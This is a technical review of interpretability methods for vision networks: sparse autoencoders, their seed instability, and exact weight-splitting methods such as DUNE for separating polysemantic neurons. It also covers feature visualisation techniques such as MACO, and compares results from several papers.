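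TopK SAEs avoid this problem by dropping the penalty. Instead, they keep the k largest feature activations and set the rest to zero, so a researcher can choose the number of active features directly. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of images, which lets some images use more features than others. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, also tested gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Matryoshka SAEs have nested dictionaries. The smallest group of features is trained to reconstruct the layer as well as it can alone, and so is each larger group, which includes the smaller ones.

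### Reading a neuron through the features

The decoder's output is a weighted sum, so it can be read one neuron at a time. For neuron j,

xⱼ ≈ bⱼ + Dⱼ₁f₁ + Dⱼ₂f₂ + … + Dⱼₙfₙ

Dⱼᵢ is the decoder weight of feature i on neuron j. The features with the largest weights on a neuron are its candidate facets. The matchstick and flame features each have a weight of 0.28 on the invented neuron. On the matchstick photograph, the neuron's activation of 7 comes from 0.28 × 25 for the matchstick plus 0.28 × 0 for the flame. On the flame photograph, the two feature activations are swapped.

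A feature with a large weight is only a candidate for explaining the neuron, because its contribution is its weight multiplied by its activation. If the feature is almost never active, it explains little of what the neuron does.

Unlike a contribution vector, an SAE does not use the neuron's inputs from the layer below. The SAE in the example can distinguish a matchstick from a flame only because the other two neurons in the same layer respond differently to them. The SAE does not show how the network computed either feature.

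### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to five early layers whose neurons Olah and colleagues had already catalogued. The expansion factor rose from 2 in the first layer to 8 in the last two, mixed3a and mixed3b. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled ten positions per image, favouring those with large activations.

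Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, and Olah and colleagues had suspected that it was polysemantic. Of the three SAE features with the largest weights on it, two each detect curves in one of these orientations, and the third responds to both, as the neuron does. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more with a higher λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, and the maximum activations of the single-curve features rose.

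This supports Gorton's suspicion. If the two curves rarely appear at the same position, a feature that points between them reconstructs either one badly, so other features must also activate to correct it, and a higher λ penalises that more. However, the number of facets found depends on λ, which the researcher chooses. Someone who had trained only the first SAE might have concluded that the neuron has three facets. A higher λ also generally makes the reconstruction less accurate, so the cleanest split may not be the most faithful.

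Gorton found similar splits in other neurons. Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise neuron 44 in the layer conv2d1. The SAE divided it into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. Another neuron, mixed3b/n/376, responds to boundaries, and most strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. These two features are closely related, so an SAE can split a neuron that many people would not call polysemantic.

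The SAE also found curve detectors that do not correspond to any single neuron. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations between theirs. Pruning for a chosen neuron could not have found the additional detectors, because the network represents them only as combinations of neurons. Gorton presents all these results as examples, without measuring how common they are.

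From mixed3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 has several parallel branches with different window sizes. Gorton first trained the mixed3b SAE only on the branch with 5×5 windows to save computing time, expecting each feature to stay in the branch that suited it best. Gorton later corrected this assumption after training an SAE on the whole layer. Some features had about 80 per cent of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch, others had almost none, and many seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the main findings stand. But an SAE trained on one branch can miss features that extend into others, and some of these could be facets of the neuron under study.

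Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e, with k = 32 and an expansion factor of 16. In mixed4b, features concentrated in the 5×5 branch mostly responded to animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left. In mixed4d and mixed4e, features concentrated in that branch were more often specific to a species. Colour features in mixed4d relied heavily on a 1×1 branch, which processes only one position at a time.

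Mixed4e also contains channel 55, the neuron for cats, foxes and cars, but Bozoukov does not report how it splits.

### SAEs on vision transformers

In a vision transformer, each image patch has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers often call these numbers neurons too, but features are less likely to line up with individual numbers here because no ReLU acts directly on the list. Most SAE work on vision transformers decomposes the residual stream.

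Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on layer 11 of two 12-layer transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. Unlike CLIP, DINOv2 learned without captions. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature responded most strongly to lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to accidents in both photographs and cartoons. The team found no DINOv2 equivalent for either CLIP feature.

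They conclude that training with captions leads to more abstract concepts. This is plausible, but the evidence that DINOv2 lacks these concepts is that one SAE did not find them, and another SAE trained on DINOv2 might find them.

Stevens and colleagues also tested features by changing their activations from f to f′ and passing the result to the rest of the model. They add the original reconstruction error back, which gives

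x′ = x + D(f′ − f)

The change therefore affects only the directions of the chosen features. Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature changed a classifier's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" feature in DINOv2 changed the label of sandy areas to earth or water and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged. Both features had the expected effect, but Stevens and colleagues chose these examples by hand.

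*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) decomposed several layers of a larger CLIP model, using the token that summarises the whole image. It compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with expansion factors from 1 to 64. Even when the SAE was no wider than the layer, about 90 per cent of its features scored higher than the original neurons for similarity among the images that strongly activate them.

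This result is evidence about why the neurons were mixed. If CLIP's features were merely rotated relative to its neurons, an SAE with an expansion factor of 1 could be enough. But in the last layer, the Matryoshka SAE of this width recovered only 66.8 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 78.2 per cent for one 64 times as wide. New axes clearly help, and extra features help further, as expected if the layer is in superposition. Both SAEs could use only about 20 features per image, however, so it is hard to separate rotation from superposition completely.

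Olson and colleagues asked whether features match broader categories than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained SAEs on all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model and compared the classes that activated each feature with WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts. Only 479 of the 491,520 SAE features, about one in a thousand, covered more than 99 per cent of the classes in a category, but this was more than the 6 among the same number of random directions and none among the 61,440 original units. One layer had features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

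*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives the most extensive decomposition, covering every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled photographs. It labels 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total. Features in early layers were often tied to the patch grid. One responded to L-shaped corners only when they fell neatly within a patch. An early layer also had curve detectors that together covered every angle, as in InceptionV1. A later feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Features in the middle layers were harder to name, and included vanishing points and the gap between two objects.

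The paper then traces which features in one layer drive those in the next, forming circuits. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, it found features for green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes in layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and Granny Smiths in layer 9. In the transformer trained on labels, circuits made of features preserved 94.1 per cent of the class score, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 61.4 per cent for circuits made of neurons. The gap was larger for DINOv2 and CLIP.

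### Reconstruction error and dead features

An SAE never reconstructs a layer perfectly, and the reconstruction gets worse as fewer features are allowed to be active. In the 2025 study of CLIP, an SAE limited to one active feature per image recovered 31.3 per cent of the variation, rising to 66.8 per cent with 20 features and 74.9 per cent with 50. (The caption of the study's table gives an expansion factor of 16, but the figures match those for an SAE as wide as the layer.) Features became less focused on one concept as the limit rose, so a researcher has to trade clearer features against a more accurate reconstruction.

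The missing part can matter for the network's performance. Olson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the original activations and on SAE features. For DINOv2, the features gave slightly better accuracy on ImageNet (83.8 per cent, compared with 83.2), but accuracy on artistic renditions of the same classes fell from 75.2 to 66.3 per cent. For ResNet, the features did worse on all five sets of images.

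Wider SAEs reduce the reconstruction error. The error can also be kept as an explicit term, as Stevens and colleagues do when they change a feature. The residual replacement model includes the error in its circuits, where one such term helps activate a feature that detects the left side of objects. This makes the error visible but leaves part of the circuit unexplained.

Some features, called dead features, never activate. If a feature's value before the ReLU is negative for every input, its derivative is zero, so training has no signal to revive it. Bozoukov cites a language-model SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. To limit the problem, Bozoukov used TopK and tied the encoder's weights to the decoder's. Olson and colleagues instead raised λ gradually at the start of training. Dead features waste capacity, but they seem less serious than the other problems because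 they are easy to detect and ignore.

### Different seeds, different features

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. If an SAE recovered the features that a network uses, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one, maximising the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

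Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42 per cent of their features. Larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were still easy to interpret, so any one SAE probably misses some meaningful features. The features of TopK SAEs varied more with the seed than those of SAEs trained with the ‖f‖₁ penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition, but not a unique list of the model's features.

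Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same problem in vision models. They measured the agreement between two dictionaries of n features as

stability = max over pairings of (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ · d′ᵢ

Here dᵢ is a feature's direction in one dictionary and d′ᵢ is its partner's direction in the other, both scaled to length 1. Identical dictionaries score 1, while TopK SAEs on DINOv2 scored about 0.54. Fel and colleagues suggest that roughly half the features reappear when the seed changes, although the average would be the same if every feature had only a loose match.

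Their remedy is to build the features from real activations. They use k-means to reduce the training activations to 32,000 centres, C, and write the dictionary (with one feature per row) as

D = WC + Λ

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of the centres. Λ allows departures from these averages up to a small, fixed size. Together, these constraints prevent a feature from pointing in a direction far from anything the network produces. The concept vectors of O'Mahony and colleagues were also averages of real activations.

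The results on DINOv2 looked excellent. The table below includes Convex NMF, an older method that also builds its dictionary from data. Stable rank is a rough count of the directions along which the features mainly lie.

| Method | Variation recovered | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with ‖f‖₁ penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 141.6 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 6.7 |
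| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 5.9 |

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that this stability is not real, because the archetypal SAEs in the comparison all started with the same decoder. Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode supports this. It sets W to a fixed pattern and Λ to zero, so runs that share centres begin with identical dictionaries whatever the seed. Any two SAEs would also agree perfectly if they shared a seed, but this would not make their features more real.

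*Ablating Archetypes* also criticises the use of cosine similarity. If all the features lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, even badly matched pairs look similar. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second coordinates have opposite signs. The low stable rank of the archetypal dictionary suggests that this could be a problem here.

These criticisms undermine the stability result more than the rest of the paper. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects and checked whether each type of object had its own feature. Archetypal SAEs scored about 95 per cent, compared with 81 to 83 per cent for TopK. However, the dictionary had exactly as many features as there were types of object, and nobody would know the number of concepts in a real layer.

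Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results on this instability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Paulo and Belrose found a much lower figure, 42 per cent, but the two studies used different models, numbers of features and matching rules. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

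The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions changed. For a polysemantic neuron, this would make the combined contribution of a group of features reproducible, but not the way it divides into facets. Gerasimov and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on random networks can produce plausible features, so an easily interpreted feature may still be an artefact of one run.

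One proposed method pools the features from several sparse autoencoders (SAEs), removes duplicates and starts a new SAE from the features that reappear most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed the layer almost as well as an ordinary one. The drawback is having to train several SAEs first.

Other remedies change how a single SAE learns. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder with a search for the best few features for each input. An ordinary encoder uses one fixed multiplication, which cannot fully correct for overlaps between features. Across four vision and language settings, their dictionaries were 17.6 per cent more consistent between seeds than the average of six kinds of SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026), tested on the language model Gemma 2, also reports better agreement between seeds.

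*Sparse CLIP* (2026) makes CLIP's features sparse during training, so no SAE is needed afterwards. The model performs competitively, but its features explain only that model, not an existing CLIP.

### One dictionary for a whole layer

Even a perfectly stable dictionary, because it describes the whole layer, can reconstruct a single neuron poorly. Training minimises the total error over all neurons, and this total can be low even when the reconstruction is poor for a neuron whose activations vary little. A researcher studying one neuron should therefore check that neuron's error separately.

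The neuron also has a decoder weight for every feature, often thousands of them, so the researcher has to decide how many features to count as facets. Ranking features by their average contribution on the neuron's top-activating images shortens the list, but it does not change how the SAE divides the layer into features. If the dictionary has separate features for twenty breeds of dog, a neuron that responds to all dogs alike will appear to have twenty facets.

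Training an SAE on a whole layer is also a lot of work for one neuron. Gorton used 5 billion activations per SAE, and Stevens and colleagues used 100 million. That effort makes more sense for studying many neurons in the same layer. For a single neuron, the alternative is to split its weights exactly, an approach researchers have compared directly with SAEs.

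## Splitting a neuron's weights into parts that add up exactly

Before the ReLU, a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of its inputs. If we divide its weights w into lists that add up to w, the results from those lists add up to the neuron's own result on every possible image:

w = w⁽¹⁾ + w⁽²⁾, so w · x = w⁽¹⁾ · x + w⁽²⁾ · x

We can therefore replace the neuron with several subunits, each using one of the lists of weights, without changing the network's outputs. This works for any division, including a useless one into two half-strength copies of the neuron. The hard part is finding a division that gives each facet its own subunit.

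### Finding a channel that two classes share

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the 2,048 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They looked for channels that matter to two classes but respond to each class through different inputs.

They measured how much a channel matters to a class by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the class score, much as PURE does for a single neuron. They counted a channel as relevant to a class if it contributed more than 3 per cent of the layer's total on more than three quarters of the class's training photographs. This threshold is demanding, since an equal share would be about 0.05 per cent.

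A channel may be relevant to two classes because it detects something they share, such as the snout of two dog breeds. To exclude these cases, Hesse and colleagues averaged the channel's contribution vectors over the photographs of each class, and called the channel polysemantic only if the cosine similarity between the two averages was below 0.5. They chose this cutoff by hand, after finding that almost all the pairs of classes below it were far apart in WordNet.

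One such channel, number 1660, is relevant to "digital clock" and "cauliflower". Its two averages have a similarity of 0.47, just below the cutoff, so the two facets still share much of their input.

The search relies on class labels, so it cannot separate facets within one class, such as the storefronts and rows of produce that excite the "grocery store" neuron. It also misses facets that do not correspond to an ImageNet class.

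### Two subunits and a residual

Hesse and colleagues replace the channel with three subunits, each of which starts with a copy of its weights. They then compare the average contribution of each input i on the two classes, written r⁽¹⁾ᵢ and r⁽²⁾ᵢ. The input belongs only to the second class if

ρ r⁽²⁾ᵢ > r⁽¹⁾ᵢ

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower ρ demands a bigger difference. The same test with the classes swapped finds the inputs that belong only to the first. Each class's subunit loses the inputs that belong only to the other class.

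Both subunits keep the inputs that belong to neither class alone, which would count those inputs twice. The third subunit, the residual, therefore keeps only these shared inputs, and the network subtracts it:

w = w⁽¹⁾ + w⁽²⁾ − w⁽ʳ⁾

A program chooses the ρ that makes each subunit respond most strongly to its own class relative to the other subunit.

We can apply this to the invented neuron with weights (2, 2, 1) for matchsticks, flames and texture. Its contribution vectors are (6, 0, 1) for the matchstick photograph and (0, 6, 1) for the flame. The texture contributes equally to both, so it is a shared input:

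(2, 2, 1) = (2, 0, 1) + (0, 2, 1) − (0, 0, 1)

On the matchstick photograph, the three subunits have activations of 7, 1 and 1, and 7 + 1 − 1 gives the original 7. The weights (2, 0, 1) are the ones left after we pruned the neuron for a matchstick. Pruning discards the rest of the neuron, whereas this method keeps it in the other subunits.

The split of channel 1660 worked well on photographs not used to make it. One subunit closely followed the original channel on digital clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse. An optimised picture of the original channel contains both cauliflower patterns and parts of clocks. The subunits' pictures are cleaner, although faint cauliflower patterns remain in the one for clocks. Hesse and colleagues suggest that these patterns may come from inputs the two subunits still share.

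They then split every polysemantic channel they had found in the layer. The table shows the average activation of each subunit as a percentage of the original channel's.

| Photographs | Subunit for class 1 | Subunit for class 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Class 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The paper's text swaps the table's two negative figures, but the table is more likely to be right. The subunits have to add up to the original channel, so each row should total about 100 per cent. The table's rows total 105 and 104, while the text's figures would give 93 and 116.

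A negative activation means that a subunit's inputs inhibit it more than they excite it. The network must add the subunits' activations before it applies the ReLU, because applying the ReLU to each subunit separately would turn the −9 into 0 and make the total too high.

Because the residual averages zero, Hesse and colleagues concluded that it carries very little information. That may be true for photographs, but the average could also be zero because positive and negative contributions from the shared inputs cancel out. Optimising a picture can avoid the inputs that inhibit the subunit, which could be why traces of cauliflower appear in the picture for clocks.

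The results are also somewhat favourable because Hesse and colleagues tested only channels whose two classes already used fairly different inputs. The split is exact for any channel, but it may separate the facets less well when their inputs overlap more.

### How DUNE divides the weights

DUNE removes the need for class labels and can divide a neuron into more than two subunits. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, first published it under the name ELUDe. It has four steps:

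1. Collect the neuron's strongest activations on a set of images, counting each image position or patch separately.
2. Compute the contribution vector for each of these activations, scale it to length 1 and group the vectors with HDBSCAN.
3. Give each group a subunit, and divide the neuron's weights among the subunits.
4. Add the subunits' outputs to restore the neuron.

DUNE examines many more activations than PURE, which used 100 images per neuron. In their main experiment, Bağcı and colleagues sampled two patches from each ImageNet training photograph and, for each neuron, kept the 400,000 patches that activated it most. This is about 16 per cent of the sample, so it includes fairly weak responses as well as the strongest.

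Bağcı and colleagues required at least 1,000 contribution vectors per group and left out any that did not clearly belong to one. They then averaged the vectors in each group, giving more weight to those that HDBSCAN had assigned with more confidence. If there is only one group, DUNE does not split the neuron.

To divide the weight of input j, DUNE compares the size of that input's entry in each group's average, ignoring its sign. A set of groups S wins the input if

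ρ × (smallest entry in S) > (largest entry outside S)

If exactly one set wins, its subunits share the weight equally and the others get zero. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally.

Suppose a neuron has groups for dogs, violins and oceans, and one input's entries are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. With ρ = 0.5, dogs cannot win the input alone, because 0.5 × 0.6 is less than the 0.5 for violins. Dogs and violins win it together, because 0.5 × 0.5 is more than the 0.1 for oceans. The dog and violin subunits each get half of the weight, and the ocean subunit gets none. If the entries were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25, no set would win, and each subunit would get a third.

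A program tries 20 values of ρ for each neuron and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most to its own group and least to the others. DUNE also divides the bias in proportion to each subunit's average share of the weights.

For the invented neuron, the matchstick and flame inputs each go to one subunit, and the two subunits share the texture:

(2, 2, 1) = (2, 0, 0.5) + (0, 2, 0.5)

| Activation on the matchstick photograph | Matchstick subunit | Flame subunit | Residual | Total |
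|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse and colleagues | 7 | 1 | −1 | 7 |
| DUNE | 6.5 | 0.5 | none | 7 |

DUNE needs no residual because it never counts a weight twice. But its matchstick subunit gets only half the texture weight, although the texture contributed fully to the neuron's response to matchsticks. If the neuron had eight facets, each subunit would get only an eighth of any weight they all share.

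This would also change the optimised picture. The input that most excites DUNE's matchstick subunit is (0.97, 0, 0.24), compared with (0.89, 0, 0.45) for the subunit of Hesse and colleagues, so DUNE's picture would have about half as much texture. Both divisions restore the neuron exactly, so we can't use exactness to decide which picture is better.

### DUNE compared with sparse autoencoders

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several SAEs on the final layer of DINOv2, the vision transformer trained without captions. The layer has 768 neurons, which each method could replace with about eight times as many units. Every method used patches from ImageNet's training photographs, and the tests used its validation photographs.

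Their main measure of interpretability is a coherence score. It takes the 100 images that activate a unit most and asks how similar the whole layer's activations are at the positions where the unit responds most:

C = (‖Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ‖² − Σᵢ wᵢ²) / ((Σᵢ wᵢ)² − Σᵢ wᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the list of the layer's activations for image i, scaled to length 1, and wᵢ is the unit's activation for that image, scaled to between 0 and 1. C is the average cosine similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on the images that activate the unit strongly. It is 1 if the images all produce the same pattern of activations.

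Three vision-language models also compared the methods two at a time. Each model saw the top nine images for a unit from each method and chose the more coherent set, and the majority choice won. Bağcı and colleagues measured fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the layer's activations that a method recovers, and with the accuracy of a classifier given the reconstructed activations.

The win rates in the table come from the first version of the paper. A matching pursuit SAE selects its features one at a time, choosing each to account for what the previous ones left over.

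| Method | Coherence (× 100) | Judges' win rate | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 45.4% | 100% | 84.3% |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 48.9% | 88.6% | 82.2% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 50.6 | 58.3% | 89.2% | 82.1% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 62.2% | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 52.1 | 52.7% | 88.7% | 82.1% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 60.4% | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.85 | 67.0% | 100% | 84.3% |

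DUNE had the highest coherence and kept the classifier's accuracy, while these SAEs lost 1.4 to 3 points. It also had the highest coherence on a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, at 71.1 compared with 59.2 for the best SAE.

The current version of the paper adds Semi-NMF, an older method that rebuilds activations from non-negative amounts of learned features. The judges ranked it first on DINOv2, although its R² was only 57 per cent. A method can therefore produce very coherent groups of images while losing much of what the layer represents. On the transformer trained with labels, however, they ranked it eighth out of twelve.

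When Bağcı and colleagues divided the neurons' inputs at random into the same number of subunits as DUNE uses, the reconstruction was still exact, but the coherence was 35.7, about the same as for the original neurons. Having more units therefore does not by itself explain DUNE's coherence. This control is the best evidence that grouping the contribution vectors finds real structure.

Another experiment shows that the coherence score can be misleading. It grouped raw activations instead of contributions and measured how closely each new activation matched a group. This method scored 80.1, far above DUNE, but the judges preferred DUNE. The high score is expected because the method looks for similar activations, which is what the coherence score measures. The method has no direct connection to the inputs that excite a particular neuron.

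The SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage. Bağcı and colleagues chose the SAEs' settings to balance reconstruction against sparsity, not to maximise coherence. Their SAE with the ordinary ‖f‖₁ penalty recovered 47.8 per cent of the variation, while Fel and colleagues reported 83.9 per cent for this type of SAE on DINOv2. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that not every SAE was well tuned.

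DUNE had the highest coherence in all eight further comparisons, which varied the layer, the network and the number of units, but the judges ranked it first in only four. It did worst on ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network, where the judges ranked it fourth of six. On a second similarity score, which also includes weaker activations, DUNE scored 18.5, hardly higher than the original neurons (18.2), while a matching pursuit SAE scored 33.0. This is a weak result for a method meant to split the channels of convolutional networks as well as the neurons of transformers.

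The exact value of ρ seems to matter little. In a smaller run on DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues used the same ρ for every neuron, and coherence stayed between 61.9 and 64.5 for all values from 0.05 to 0.95. Only ρ = 1 gave much lower coherence, at 50.1. Choosing ρ separately for each neuron gave about 62.7, no better than most of the fixed values.

That smaller run split 673 of the layer's 768 neurons, or 88 per cent. Some of these neurons may not be polysemantic, since the groups can also represent related facets, such as the left-facing and right-facing heads that excite a dog-head neuron.

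### Stability and computing time

DUNE avoids the random starting weights that make an SAE's features change with the seed. Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same data and matched the units between runs. The matched units had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 for DUNE, 0.87 for the archetypal SAE, 0.81 for the TopK SAE and 0.51 for the Matryoshka SAE.

DUNE scored below a perfect 1 because the clustering program adds numbers in parallel, and the order can vary. This causes tiny rounding errors that sometimes change the number of groups, so some divisions must depend on very small differences. The test also used the same photographs for all three runs, so it does not show whether different photographs would produce the same subunits.

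Processing the DINOv2 layer took 26 to 30 hours on one graphics card, or about two minutes per neuron. This makes DUNE practical for studying a single neuron, whereas an SAE must learn features for the whole layer. After the split, the network runs about as fast as one with an SAE and needs much less memory.

### Removing a concept from a caption

If a subunit represents one facet, changing its activation should affect only that facet. Bağcı and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes photographs. They applied DUNE to a layer of its vision network and labelled the subunits automatically.

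The model originally described one photograph as a black dog in a bandana and sunglasses on a red motorcycle. Suppressing the subunits labelled "dog" made it describe a man wearing the bandana and sunglasses instead. Other changes were less precise. An attempt to turn two sleeping cats into bears produced a red panda and left one of the cats. The settings were chosen separately for each example, so the examples show what is possible rather than what usually happens.

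The current version of the paper includes a larger test, with 2,955 pairs of a photograph and a concept to remove from its caption. A good change removes the target concept and keeps the others, so Bağcı and colleagues multiplied the removal rate by the retention rate. They tried 45 settings for each method, varying how many units they changed and how strongly. The table shows each method's best setting.

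| Method | Target removed | Other concepts kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE | 69.1% | 56.3% | 38.9% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 52.9% | 60.4% | 31.9% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 47.5% | 64.0% | 30.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 47.7% | 59.9% | 28.6% |
| Original neurons | 55.4% | 41.3% | 22.9% |
| Archetypal SAE | 45.0% | 46.0% | 20.7% |

DUNE did much better than the original neurons, which suggests that its subunits separate concepts that the neurons mix. This test is more informative than the coherence score because it measures what the subunits do in the network, not just which images excite them. But even at its best setting, DUNE lost almost half of the concepts that should have stayed, and several SAEs overtook it when the changes were stronger.

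The test also shows a practical benefit of exactness. Inserting the archetypal SAE removed about a fifth of the other concepts from the captions, even when none of its features were changed. With DUNE, 97.1 per cent remained, compared with 97.2 per cent for the original network.

### Sparse weights and dense activations

Most of the SAEs in the DINOv2 comparison had a target of 20 active features per patch, out of about 6,000. DUNE doesn't limit how many subunits are active. Each subunit is a weighted sum without its own ReLU, so it usually has some activation, positive or negative, on every patch. On the matchstick photograph, for example, the texture still gives the invented neuron's flame subunit an activation of 0.5.

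DUNE is therefore sparse in its weights rather than its activations. A subunit has a weight of zero for every input that belongs only to other facets, so it has fewer incoming connections than the original neuron. Unlike an SAE, DUNE doesn't provide a short list of the concepts present in an image. To find out what a subunit represents, a researcher has to decide how strong an activation must be to count.

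Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, and measured how well automatically written descriptions matched each unit. DUNE scored 75.9, the original neurons 62.1 and a BatchTopK SAE 80.7. When they ignored activations below a 25 per cent threshold, DUNE's score rose to 85.5, higher than every other method at that threshold.

DUNE also treats each neuron separately. If 50 neurons respond to dogs, the layer may have 50 dog subunits, whereas an SAE could represent dogs with one feature. This doesn't matter for studying one neuron, but it makes the whole layer harder to summarise. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing subunits that are strongly correlated with others, but the remaining subunits would no longer add up exactly to the original neurons.

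So far, DUNE works only on linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, which look at one position at a time. It cannot split attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different patches.

Unlike PURE's groups, a DUNE subunit has its own activation, which a search can maximise. However, Bağcı and colleagues illustrate subunits only with the photographs that activate them most, and show no optimised pictures of them, even in their appendices.

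## Producing a picture of a separated part

To optimise a picture, a program needs a number it can trace back to the pixels and increase step by step. Pruned networks, subunits and SAE features all provide one, but PURE's groups do not.

### What the search maximises

| Separated part | Number to maximise | Layers before the part |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron in a pruned network | f(x), using the remaining weights | Pruned |
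| Subunit k | w⁽ᵏ⁾ · u(x) | Unchanged |
| Concept vector v | v · h(x) | Unchanged |
| SAE feature k | eₖ · (h(x) − b) + cₖ | Unchanged |
| PURE group | None | Unchanged |

Here u(x) holds the neuron's inputs from the layer below, h(x) holds the activations of its own layer, and eₖ is the encoder's list of weights for feature k. These numbers exist at every position in the image, so the program has to combine them into one number. In vision transformers, Zhu and Cangelosi combine the activations across all patches.

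An SAE also has a decoder direction for each feature, which describes what the feature adds to the layer rather than what activates it. In the earlier example, the matchstick feature had the decoder direction (0.28, 0.96, 0), and the flame photograph produced the activations (7, 0, 24). Their dot product is 1.96, so the direction responds slightly to flames. An encoder with the weights (0.26, 0.97, −0.08) gives about 25 for the matchstick and zero for the flame. Because of the negative weight, a search using the encoder avoids flames, while a search along the decoder direction would not.

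The formula in the table leaves out the encoder's final ReLU on purpose. If the feature is inactive on the starting image, the ReLU makes the derivative zero and the search can't begin. Maximising the value before the ReLU avoids this.

PURE only assigns a photograph to the nearest group. Hesse and colleagues call this separation "virtual" and note that it makes feature visualisation difficult or even impossible. A researcher can still use a group's photographs to guide a search for images that activate the original neuron, as Nguyen and colleagues did by starting from averaged images.

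### Keeping the picture natural

Most current methods don't adjust the pixels directly. They use a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Slow waves carry broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves carry fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. If z lists the waves and F⁻¹ turns them back into an image, each step of Zhu and Cangelosi's search is

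x = τ(F⁻¹(z))

z ← z + η ∂f(x)/∂z

At every step, the program picks a new random transformation τ, such as a rotation, a change of size or a small shift like those Nguyen and colleagues used.

This works less well for large modern networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that pictures optimised for a vision transformer had far more energy in the fast waves than real photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes every wave's magnitude at its average over ImageNet and lets the search change only the phases φ:

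φ⋆ = argmax over φ of the average of f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) over random τ

Here r holds the magnitudes, which MACO keeps fixed because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two transformations, added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. The older Fourier method used ten in the MACO paper's comparison.

More natural pictures excite the network less. On one vision transformer, MACO's pictures had an average class score of about 5.1. Removing the crops raised the score to 8.18, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the pictures became less like real photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing some of what a network has learned may require a picture that departs from natural magnitudes.

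In a user study, 174 people tried to predict which of two partly covered photographs would excite an output neuron more. MACO's pictures helped them more than the older method's, which were not significantly better than no picture.

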